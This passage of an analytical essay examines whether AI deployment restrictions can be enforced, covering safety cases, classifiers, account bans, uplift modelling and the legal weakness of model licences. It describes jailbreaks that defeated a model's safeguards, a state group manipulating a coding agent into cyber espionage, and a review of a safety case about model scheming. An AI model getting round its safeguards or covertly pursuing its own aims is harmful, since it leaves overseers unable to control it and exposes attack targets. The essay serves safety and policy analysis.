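# Whether Deployment Restrictions on General-Purpose AI Models Can Be Enforced

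## What a deployment restriction is and why safety claims rely on it

A deployment restriction is a limit that a developer or government sets on how people may use a released AI model, who may use it, or how much access they get. Developers rely on these limits when they call a powerful model safe, because that claim is usually conditional. For example, a model may be acceptable as a programming assistant provided that nobody uses it to break into other people's computers. Once millions of people have access, the claim holds only if somebody can enforce that condition.

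A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating a contract, summarising a medical paper and writing computer code, because its developer trained it on a very large and varied body of data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units affect one another. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

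The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers put safeguards, the technical measures meant to stop forbidden use, in both. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they may add a classifier to the system, which is a separate program that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones. The classifier runs on a server, and someone who copies only the model's weights does not get it.

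### Four ways to reach a model

Most people use a model through the developer's own app or website. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A shop's customer-service chatbot may work this way, using another company's model under the shop's name. Customers can also rent a model from a cloud company such as Amazon, which runs it in its own data centres under an agreement with the developer. Finally, people can download a model's weights if the developer has published them, which makes it an open-weight model.

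| Route | Who can see the use | Who can change the model or its safeguards | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's API | The developer sees requests and answers; the customer sees the product around them | The developer; the customer adds instructions and tools | The developer, by closing an account or withdrawing the model |
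| Another company's cloud | The cloud company, and the developer as far as their agreement allows | The developer and the cloud company, as they have agreed | The cloud company directly; the developer through the agreement |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A developer that can read every API request may still not know what the answers are for. A request to repair code looks much the same whether the code belongs to a payroll program or a virus. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. They write that API providers can monitor use and apply consistent settings but have a narrow view of downstream uses.

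A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud has to arrange any visibility it wants into how the model is used. When the American developer Anthropic launched its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required all traffic on them to be retained for 30 days, both on its own services and on third parties'. The company wanted the records to detect new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and attacks spread over many requests.

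Once people download a model's weights, the developer can no longer observe use or trace abuse to its source, as Tse and colleagues explain, and its fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned, or further trained, thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Whoever runs a copy controls how it is used. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can supervise its staff's use more closely than any outside developer could, but nobody supervises a criminal who runs the same model.

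### Restrictions on use, on users and on access

Anthropic's June launch applies all three kinds of restriction to a single model. In April 2026 the company had given an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider access, and a public version followed in less than three months. Fable 5 is that public version, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

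The restriction most customers encounter is the one on use. They may use Fable 5 to write, repair and migrate software, but not to attack computers. One early customer reported that it migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. Classifiers screen for requests related to cyberattacks, most requests in biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. The system sends flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and conceded that some flagged requests would be harmless. Anthropic also lists forbidden uses in a written acceptable use policy, which is enforceable to the extent the law allows.

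Mythos 5 carries a restriction on users. At launch only the Glasswing partners could have it with the cybersecurity safeguards off.

Developers can restrict the level of access coarsely, by selling a model's answers instead of handing over its weights, or more finely, by varying which safeguards apply to which users. Under Anthropic's plan for biologists, for example, a small number of researchers would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

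The three kinds support one another, because many requests are dual-use. Anthropic observed that the same query can be beneficial from a security professional and dangerous from a malicious actor. Someone who asks for the weak point in a piece of network software may maintain it or may intend to rob its users, and the text of the request often does not show which. A classifier strict enough to stop the thief therefore also hinders the maintainer, so the company accommodates maintainers by asking who they are.

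### What a safety case contains

Engineers in dangerous industries have long used safety cases to make conditional claims of safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites this established definition and traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An engineer working to this definition would certify a pump as safe only for a certain fluid, at a certain pressure, in a certain plant.

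*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to the most capable general-purpose systems. It divides a safety case into objectives that define "safe enough", arguments for why the system meets them, evidence that supports those arguments, and a scope, which is the range of conditions under which the case holds.

On their account a developer should write several things into the scope:

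- the system itself, including its architecture and training
- its safeguards
- the intended deployment setting, such as access through an API only or release of the weights
- the period for which the case is valid
- the changes that require an updated case, which might include further training or a wider circle of users
- assumptions, for example that a safeguard resists jailbreaks, and uses that fall outside the case, such as medical diagnosis

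In the worked example, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, while an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected policy violations to a staff member. The safety case covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, as well as some additional training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. The objective is to keep the annual chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The example's description of the system includes some enforcement measures. If the staff member stops reading the flags, the system in operation no longer matches that description, even if the model hasn't changed.

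For Fable 5, a scope like this would have to name the model, its classifiers, the fallback to Opus 4.8 and the retention of traffic. Switching off the cybersecurity classifiers would require a new safety case, because that would turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5. A new jailbreak might also require one, and Buhl and colleagues give it as an example of a trigger for an update. They add in a footnote that the case may need to address how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use, which matters a great deal for a model sold to the public.

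Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of deployment. In the older tradition, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They compare aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. Buhl and colleagues, however, call the safety case a living document and recommend, for example, that a developer who claims a certain success rate for a safeguard keep measuring that rate after release. Both positions assume that someone can still see how people use the model. A developer can do this with enough effort when the model runs on its own servers, but for downloaded copies it would depend on outside researchers and reports of harm.

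### Why the scope is hard to draw

A railway signalling system is used on known tracks by trained operators, but once a general-purpose model is on public sale, the public can use it for anything. Buhl and colleagues therefore consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for such a model one by one. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release. They also point out that developers have a commercial interest in the widest scope they can defend, and that society shares this interest to the extent that a wider scope allows more beneficial uses.

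A safety case can be limited to one setting and still leave its scope unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six outside reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The case covered only "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell from the published case whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether the "model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They worried about how long the case would stay valid, because Google DeepMind was working to strengthen some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking. The reviewers had little contact with the company, so it may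 have had answers that it did not publish.

Safety claims are also harder to support when one company builds on another's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical firm, RobotCorp, which writes a safety case for an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, and treats the underlying model as part of the environment, which the case relies on but does not assure. This is reasonable, since RobotCorp did not train the model. But if the model's developer likewise assumes that customers will deploy the model responsibly, neither company's safety case covers failures that arise from the way the model and its deployment interact.

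### From "safe if used like this" to "safe to release"

"Fable 5 is safe for writing software" is a scoped safety claim, which holds if people stay within the conditions. To claim that the model is safe to release to everyone, whether or not they stay within those conditions, Anthropic also needs the premise that people who want to use it for attacks will mostly fail, or will succeed so slowly that the company catches them first. That premise is about enforcement, so tests of how well the model writes software can't support it.

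Some models can be shown to be safe without relying on deployment restrictions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an inability argument, that a system cannot do a harmful thing even without safeguards, from a control argument, that it cannot do so with the safeguards in place. A model too weak to help a hacker is equally weak on all four routes, at least until somebody trains it further or builds better tools around it. Developers of earlier models relied largely on inability arguments. Anthropic could not do so for Fable 5, because it had stated that the model's cybersecurity abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. As models improve, inability arguments will apply to fewer of them, and more safety claims will depend on restrictions.

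Anthropic did offer evidence that its restrictions could be enforced. In an external bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers without producing a universal jailbreak, one that works broadly. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies the models, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

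Within weeks, a jailbreak technique called this premise into question. It prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. They were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would block others. Anthropic could suspend the service and add a classifier because the model ran on systems the company could still access. Anthropic has continued to rely on safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published that November, again described two versions of one underlying model and gave Fable's strong safeguards as the reason the company could offer that version to all users.

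A developer that publishes weights has to make its safety case without this second chance. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an openly released system offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. They conclude that its safety case may need more foresight about future risks. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models treat a dangerous ability as a warning sign at a lower level than they would for a closed model, because they will not control most of the protections that work at the point of use.

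## What counts as enforcing a restriction

"Enforcement" can mean four things. A developer can prevent a forbidden use, so that whoever tries it gets no help. It can detect that the use has happened. It can stop the use, usually by closing an account. And the developer or a court can punish the person responsible. A company may do one of these well and another badly, so its claim to enforce a policy means little unless it specifies which of these it does.

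OpenAI (2025) drew similar distinctions in an update on its voluntary safety commitments, which listed refusals, usage monitoring, enforcement and alerts to partners as separate measures. Only prevention acts before the user has received anything, and it can work even if the developer doesn't know who the user is. Detection requires records and someone to examine them, and it may come after the damage. Stopping a use limits further harm. Punishment works largely by deterring others who hear of it, and it requires an offender whom a court can reach and who has something to lose.

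A company can enforce its usage policy without preventing later harm by the user. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account, staff reviewed it, and the company closed it for violating the usage policy. The company considered referring the account to the police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent planning of violence. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police allege that the account's holder went on to kill eight people and injure about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

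O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the suspect had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who come back after a ban, but the company found this account only once the suspect's name was public. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now refer the first account to the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegation.

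So OpenAI detected the violation and closed the account, but this did not stop the person, and before the attack OpenAI did not refer the case to anyone who could do more than close accounts. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. But many banned users can open new accounts, so a safety claim that relies on bans has to account for those who return.

### Against whom, and for how long

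A careless user might ask a programming assistant for a medical diagnosis without knowing that the rules forbid it, and one refusal is usually enough to stop them. A determined novice will rephrase the request, look up jailbreaks and open new accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. An organised group can spread a job over many accounts, have someone work on jailbreaks full time and routinely replace banned accounts. A state can do all of this with far more money and its own experts.

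Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes an espionage operation of this last kind, which the company disrupted in November 2025. A state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attempting to break into targets around the world, with human input only at a few key moments. Anthropic detected and stopped the operation but did not prevent it, since the agent had already stolen credentials and exploited vulnerabilities.

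The boundaries between these adversaries are also shifting. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its scoring system rated 33% of the accounts from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the second six months. The sample contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so better detection may explain part of the rise. Skill had become a poor guide to danger, because the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled only about 20. A more durable sign of danger was the software that attackers had built around the model, which let it carry out one stage of an attack after another. A developer can no longer assume that a novice will fail for lack of expertise when the model supplies it. Money, patience and numbers probably separate the novice from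 the organised group better than technical knowledge does.

Whether a restriction counts as enforced also depends on how long it needs to hold. A safeguard that delays a novice by three months is enough if the developer needs one month to close the gap, or if software companies need two months to repair the flaws the novice hoped to exploit, but not if the aim was to deny the help permanently. Delay loses much of its value once anyone can download a comparable open-weight model. "We enforce our policy" is therefore a much weaker claim than "a novice working alone will need at least three months to get this help from our API", which outsiders could test.

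### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about scoped safety claims can argue as follows:

1. The developer gathered the evidence for its claim under the claim's stated conditions.
2. Making the model widely available leads people to use it outside those conditions.
3. The developer cannot keep that use below the level the claim tolerates.

Therefore the claim does not show that releasing the model is safe. Someone can accept this without believing that the release is dangerous, because it means only that the developer's evidence doesn't settle the matter.

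The best reply to the premise about evidence is that developers do study people who break the rules. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, deliberately work outside the permitted uses. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI judges how likely severe harm is in the actual deployment setting, given its safeguards, and withholds a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This evidence bears directly on out-of-scope use.

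However, this evidence comes from a sample of a few dozen testers working to a deadline, while the public numbers in the millions and has no deadline. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises work by Clymer and colleagues, warns that new ways of evading safeguards will emerge during deployment and that more people will be trying. Fable 5's jailbreak emerged within weeks of a bug bounty that had found no universal jailbreak. The premise is therefore too strong for a developer with a serious red team, but it is still true that the tests cover some rule-breaking and that the public will produce more.

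Few people dispute that wide availability brings some out-of-scope use. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, according to the July and January editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). More misuse could explain the nearly eightfold rise, but so could more customers, better detection or people opening accounts in bulk. Anthropic also acts against accounts that break its rules on where it offers its service, even if they make no harmful requests. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

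The better objection is that most out-of-scope use does no harm. Asking a programming assistant for a soup recipe is outside its stated purpose but hurts no one. Some users who do cause harm would have caused the same harm without the model. To show that a release is unsafe because people will break its conditions, the sceptic needs to say how much out-of-scope use there is and how dangerous it is.

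### How much out-of-scope use a claim can bear

Let r_in be the chance that a use within the stated conditions leads to serious harm, r_out the same chance for a use outside them, and s the share of all uses that fall outside. The average risk per use is then

R = (1 − s) · r_in + s · r_out

Suppose, for illustration, that r_in is 1 in 10 million and r_out is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. If one use in a thousand is out of scope, permitted uses contribute 0.999 in 10 million to the overall rate and out-of-scope uses contribute 1 in 10 million, so the overall rate is about double the r_in the developer measured. If one use in a hundred is out of scope, the contributions are 0.99 and 10 in 10 million, and the overall rate is about eleven times r_in.

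| Share of uses out of scope (s) | Average risk per use (R) | Multiple of r_in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 9.1 million | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million | 2 |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 | 101 |

On these numbers, a developer who wants misuse to add no more than a tenth to the risk has to keep misuse to about one use in 10,000. Making the permitted uses safer would hardly help, because at s = 1%, eliminating their risk entirely would leave ten of the original eleven parts of risk.

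The formula also shows why a count of banned accounts is weak evidence of safety: r_out is an average over very different uses. Suppose there are 1,000 out-of-scope uses, of which 999 are harmless and one has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. The average is 1 in 10,000, as above. If the developer blocks all 999 harmless uses, it cuts s by a factor of about a thousand but doesn't reduce the danger. Enforcement could realistically follow this pattern because careless users are the easiest to catch.

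Many safety claims concern a yearly total, but s is a share. If a model's honest customers double and the number of attackers stays the same, s roughly halves and the average use becomes safer, but the attackers do as much damage as before. A developer that sets a yearly limit on catastrophic risk, as in the example from Buhl and colleagues, therefore needs to estimate how many dangerous attempts will succeed in a year. If the customer base is large enough, the risk can exceed that limit even when the percentage of misuse is low.

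### Persistence and cost

The number of attempts that succeed depends on how often people can try again. Suppose a developer blocks each new account 95% of the time before it obtains forbidden help. Someone who opens 20 accounts then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing with all of them, and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold the chance of any success to 5%, the developer would have to block about 99.7% of new accounts.

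This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, but real tries are rarely like that. If a classifier recognises an attacker's only technique, it will probably recognise it again on the twentieth account. In the extreme case, 5% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have none, so the chance of success stays at 5% even after 20 tries. But attackers also learn, and if the chance of a block starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point with every try, the chance that at least one of 20 tries will succeed is about 96%. The 64% is therefore a rough illustration of how a safeguard can block most single attempts but stop few persistent attackers. A developer would have to test the same attackers repeatedly to get a better estimate.

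The strongest objection to the sceptic's last premise is that enforcement may be worth a good deal without making a forbidden use impossible. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 accounts on average before one gets through. If each takes three days to set up and use, that is 60 days of work, and an attacker who gives up after 30 days fails three times in five. It may be enough for enforcement to require so much effort that most people give up, or to give the developer time to respond. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch argues that a developer can withdraw a model served through an API after clear misuse, and that small-scale misuse will probably happen, and attract notice, before large-scale misuse does. ailabwatch also complains that it is very unclear what level of assurance would satisfy OpenAI's standard for safeguards. Without such a level, nobody can decide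 whether a delay is long enough.

### The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research, turn this objection into a calculation. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that releasing it with safeguards adds less than a threshold T to expected annual harm. They call this increase uplift.

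The developer begins by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get them answered by any means available to a novice, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve relating hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues make several choices that should overstate the danger. Testers may pick the easiest requests first, they earn bonuses for success, and they are on average more competent than the novices they represent.

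Account bans need separate treatment, because a tester who kept losing accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer closes no accounts but tells testers when they would have lost one and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust that time for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

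The developer next needs estimates from experts and from tests of the model's abilities:

- a, the number of attempts that novices make per year
- D, the expected damage from one success
- f(t), the distribution of how long novices persist before giving up
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, estimated both without the assistant and with an unrestricted version of it
- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day to the unrestricted version

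For each situation, the yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long people persist:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. An unrestricted assistant would give a novice answers to r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same answers take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time that the red team measured. Novices who persist that long have the same chance of success, but fewer of them do. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

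As an invented example, suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and each needs 90 answers, which an unrestricted assistant would give at three a day. A novice who persists for those 30 days has a one in ten chance of success, and one who stops sooner has none. If half of them persist, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one a year. Now suppose that evading the safeguards adds 90 days. If only one novice in 20 persists for the full 120 days, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one success in ten years. The risk falls by nine tenths even though every answer is still obtainable. The developer then multiplies the expected number of successes by D, subtracts the risk that existed anyway, and compares the result with T.

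That covers the safeguards as they stood on the day of the test. Clymer and colleagues also have the developer keep the red team working after release. If the developer finds that risk is heading over the threshold, it promises to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access within one month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times over the deployment. At a chosen moment somebody releases a universal jailbreak that nobody can fix, and from then on every novice continues from their existing progress at the unrestricted rate. Risk climbs gradually because an attempt takes a long time even with full help. In their example it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that acts within one month is in time.

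The month starts when the developer identifies the danger, though, not when the jailbreak begins to circulate. In the example, this leaves about two months for detection. A jailbreak that a small group keeps to itself for longer could use up the whole margin. This is presumably one reason the imagined developer pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder.

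They also acknowledge the limits of the rest, calling it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and describing some of its assumptions as false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. The toy model suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. If a jailbreak lets someone do great damage in a few days, or with a handful of answers, a one-month response comes too late, and they leave such cases as an open problem. The calculation also excludes organised groups and states, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant adds no serious risk through them. That would be hard for an AI model like the one in Anthropic's espionage case.

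The calculation assumes that the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same whether or not the assistant is available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. In seven of its nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, AI systems of the time raised the total risk. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage per attack, and no one factor dominated. The paper advises against using its numbers for decisions because they are tentative. But if the pattern is right, a calculation in which AI changes only the time an attempt takes will miss part of the uplift. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak attracts no additional attempts, which seems optimistic.

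Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent. This assumption matters less here than in the example of the 20 accounts, because the expected number of successes does not depend on it, provided that each attempt's probability of success is right. But it greatly affects how bad the worst year could be, since one shared jailbreak can help every novice at once. A developer whose threshold is a maximum chance of catastrophe, rather than an average amount of harm, would need a different calculation.

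Finally, uplift depends on what novices could do without the assistant, including with help from its competitors. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models, and that two models' safeguards did not fail in their tests. They warned that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model. If a rival already gives the same help freely, a new assistant adds little to the risk, however weak its safeguards are. Its developer could then keep uplift below T while the total danger to the public remained far above T.

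## Terms of use and model licences as law

Developers write their use restrictions into terms of use and licences, so in principle they can sue people who break them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude that US courts might uphold some narrow terms, but that developers and policymakers should not count on it. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, though there were obvious cases to bring. For example, the licence terms of open image models such as Stable Diffusion would almost all prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people have used the models to make them.

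Whether a developer can enforce a model licence depends largely on whether it can sue under copyright or only under contract. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, and a licence is a permission that may come with conditions. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose firm A publishes a model under a licence that forbids surveillance. Firm B trains it further and uploads the result without that clause, and firm C downloads B's version and uses it to track dissidents. If A owns a copyright in the weights, C has no valid permission to copy them, and A can sue C directly. If A has only a contract, it may be able to sue B, but the contract doesn't bind C, which never agreed to it.

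### Whether anyone owns the weights

US copyright law requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the user says what to depict and the machine determines how. On this view, nobody owns a purely machine-made answer. Most developers disclaim ownership of their models' answers anyway and assign whatever rights may exist to the user.

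Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects the weights either. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, however they are written down, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though nobody types it by hand, so one could argue that they should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human text behind them. This distinction is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how courts would rule, and Henderson and Lemley cite no ruling on weights.

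A developer that instead claimed copyright in its training data would probably have a weak case, because most developers collected that data from other people's websites, and taking everything available involves little of the creative selection that copyright in a collection requires. A developer could also argue that its weights contain copies of text it does own, but that would help the writers and newspapers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their text. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but users can easily replace that software.

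### Who has agreed to the contract

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. This is fairly easy with direct customers, because most US courts enforce a website's terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them. In 2024 Anthropic required people to accept its terms before opening an account, and Meta required the same of anyone who downloaded its Llama models from the official source.

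The developer loses this contractual control when people pass on the model or its answers. People often upload copies of models with the terms altered or missing, and they post answers online where anyone can collect them. A rival who trains a model on those posted answers has broken no promise. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Courts sometimes let a restriction stay attached to a particular object, such as a copy of a program, when it changes hands, but a developer that disclaims ownership of an answer has nothing to attach the restriction to. Open-weight developers are in an even worse position because their licences exist to let people share the model.

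### Whether federal law displaces the contract

A customer who clicked "I agree" may still have a defence to a contract claim. Federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state law that creates rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Preemption can apply even to material that nobody owns, because Congress deliberately left some material free to copy, and a company could undo that choice if its website terms could forbid the copying. If model weights are not protected by copyright, a developer could therefore lose both its copyright claim and a contract claim that tries to stop people copying them.

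Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision. The appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected the claim because Genius was seeking the same control over copying that copyright provides.

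In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup of the federal trial court in northern California asked a broader question, whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He held that the company behind the social network X could not use its terms to stop others from collecting and selling public posts, which belonged to its users. Henderson and Lemley apply these decisions to the usual kinds of AI terms:

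| Type of term | In the developer's favour | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No training of rival models | Courts that follow *ProCD* may uphold it | It controls copying of text the developer does not own, as in *Genius*, and it restrains competition |
| Non-commercial use only | It resembles a promise to pay, which usually survives | The New York court or Judge Alsup's test could still displace it |
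| No harmful use, such as impersonating someone | It protects interests outside copyright, such as privacy | Judge Alsup's test could still displace it, and vague wording weakens it |

Henderson and Lemley illustrate the last row with a propaganda group that pastes social media posts into ChatGPT and posts the answers as replies to real users. The group is copying text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favours preemption. But OpenAI would be objecting to the deception, which copyright law doesn't address. Henderson and Lemley think such a claim might succeed.

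The terms that matter most for safety are therefore more likely to be enforceable than those that protect a developer's business, but developers have a stronger commercial motive to sue over the business terms. Preemption is a doctrine of US law, so a court in another country might uphold a contract that an American court would not.

### What a developer could win

A court normally awards damages for breach of contract to compensate for a loss, and a developer may have trouble showing one. If a customer pays $20 for a month's access and uses the model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners lose their savings, but the developer loses little that it can put a figure on. In the *X Corp.* case, the court held that the company had not shown any injury from the collection of public posts. A court can also order someone to stop, but this helps only if the developer can find that person and the person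 obeys.

Henderson and Lemley think other laws add little. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, a person with lawful access to a computer does not commit the federal hacking offence merely by using that access in a forbidden way. They therefore consider it a stretch to treat a jailbreak as hacking. Another federal statute forbids circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has taken the position that evading a model's guardrails does not count as circumvention. A developer would have a firmer claim against someone who got around its login system.

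A developer that runs its own service can close a user's account, which costs much less than suing and does not require proving a loss or owning a copyright. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer that had used its technology to build an imitation of Dean Phillips, then a presidential candidate, for a group supporting him. OpenAI cited its usage policies, and no court was involved.

Developers also have reasons not to sue over their terms. Many trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, and they rely on the argument that such terms should not stop them. A developer that sued over its own terms would be asking a judge to reject that argument. If it lost, the ruling would help others who ignore its terms. Google may face the same problem with YouTube. AI companies were widely reported to be collecting YouTube videos against its terms, and Henderson and Lemley noted in 2024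 that Google had sought no remedy.

### Why firms comply anyway

Terms can influence people who never test them in court. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers the policies of 30 developers and identifies 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman also has doubts about enforceability, especially for open-weight models, but he expects companies to comply with the licences because of the legal risk.

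A licence restriction can deter a company even if its lawyers doubt that the developer would win in court. If they see a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $3 million to defend, the expected cost is $60,000. That may be more than the company would gain from the forbidden use if another model can do the job without the restriction. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may comply to avoid litigation. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law would not enforce.

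Legal risk is a form of enforcement, but it works best on firms with assets and a reputation to protect, and few such firms plan to do anything catastrophic. Klyman doubts that the policies do much to change how the average individual user behaves.

The terms can also deter researchers whose work the developer should welcome. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 forbade users to circumvent its safety measures and had no exemption for good-faith research. A university lawyer may stop a study of the model's weaknesses because of this clause, even though a criminal would ignore it.

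A long list of forbidden uses is little evidence of how well a developer enforces them. In Klyman's sample, developers that published their weights prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for those that kept them closed. He suggests that a ban may be less of a burden to a developer that cannot enforce it against individual users. The difference could also arise because many open-weight licences contain long standard lists, or because the sample excluded open developers without any policy.

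### How licences pass their terms on

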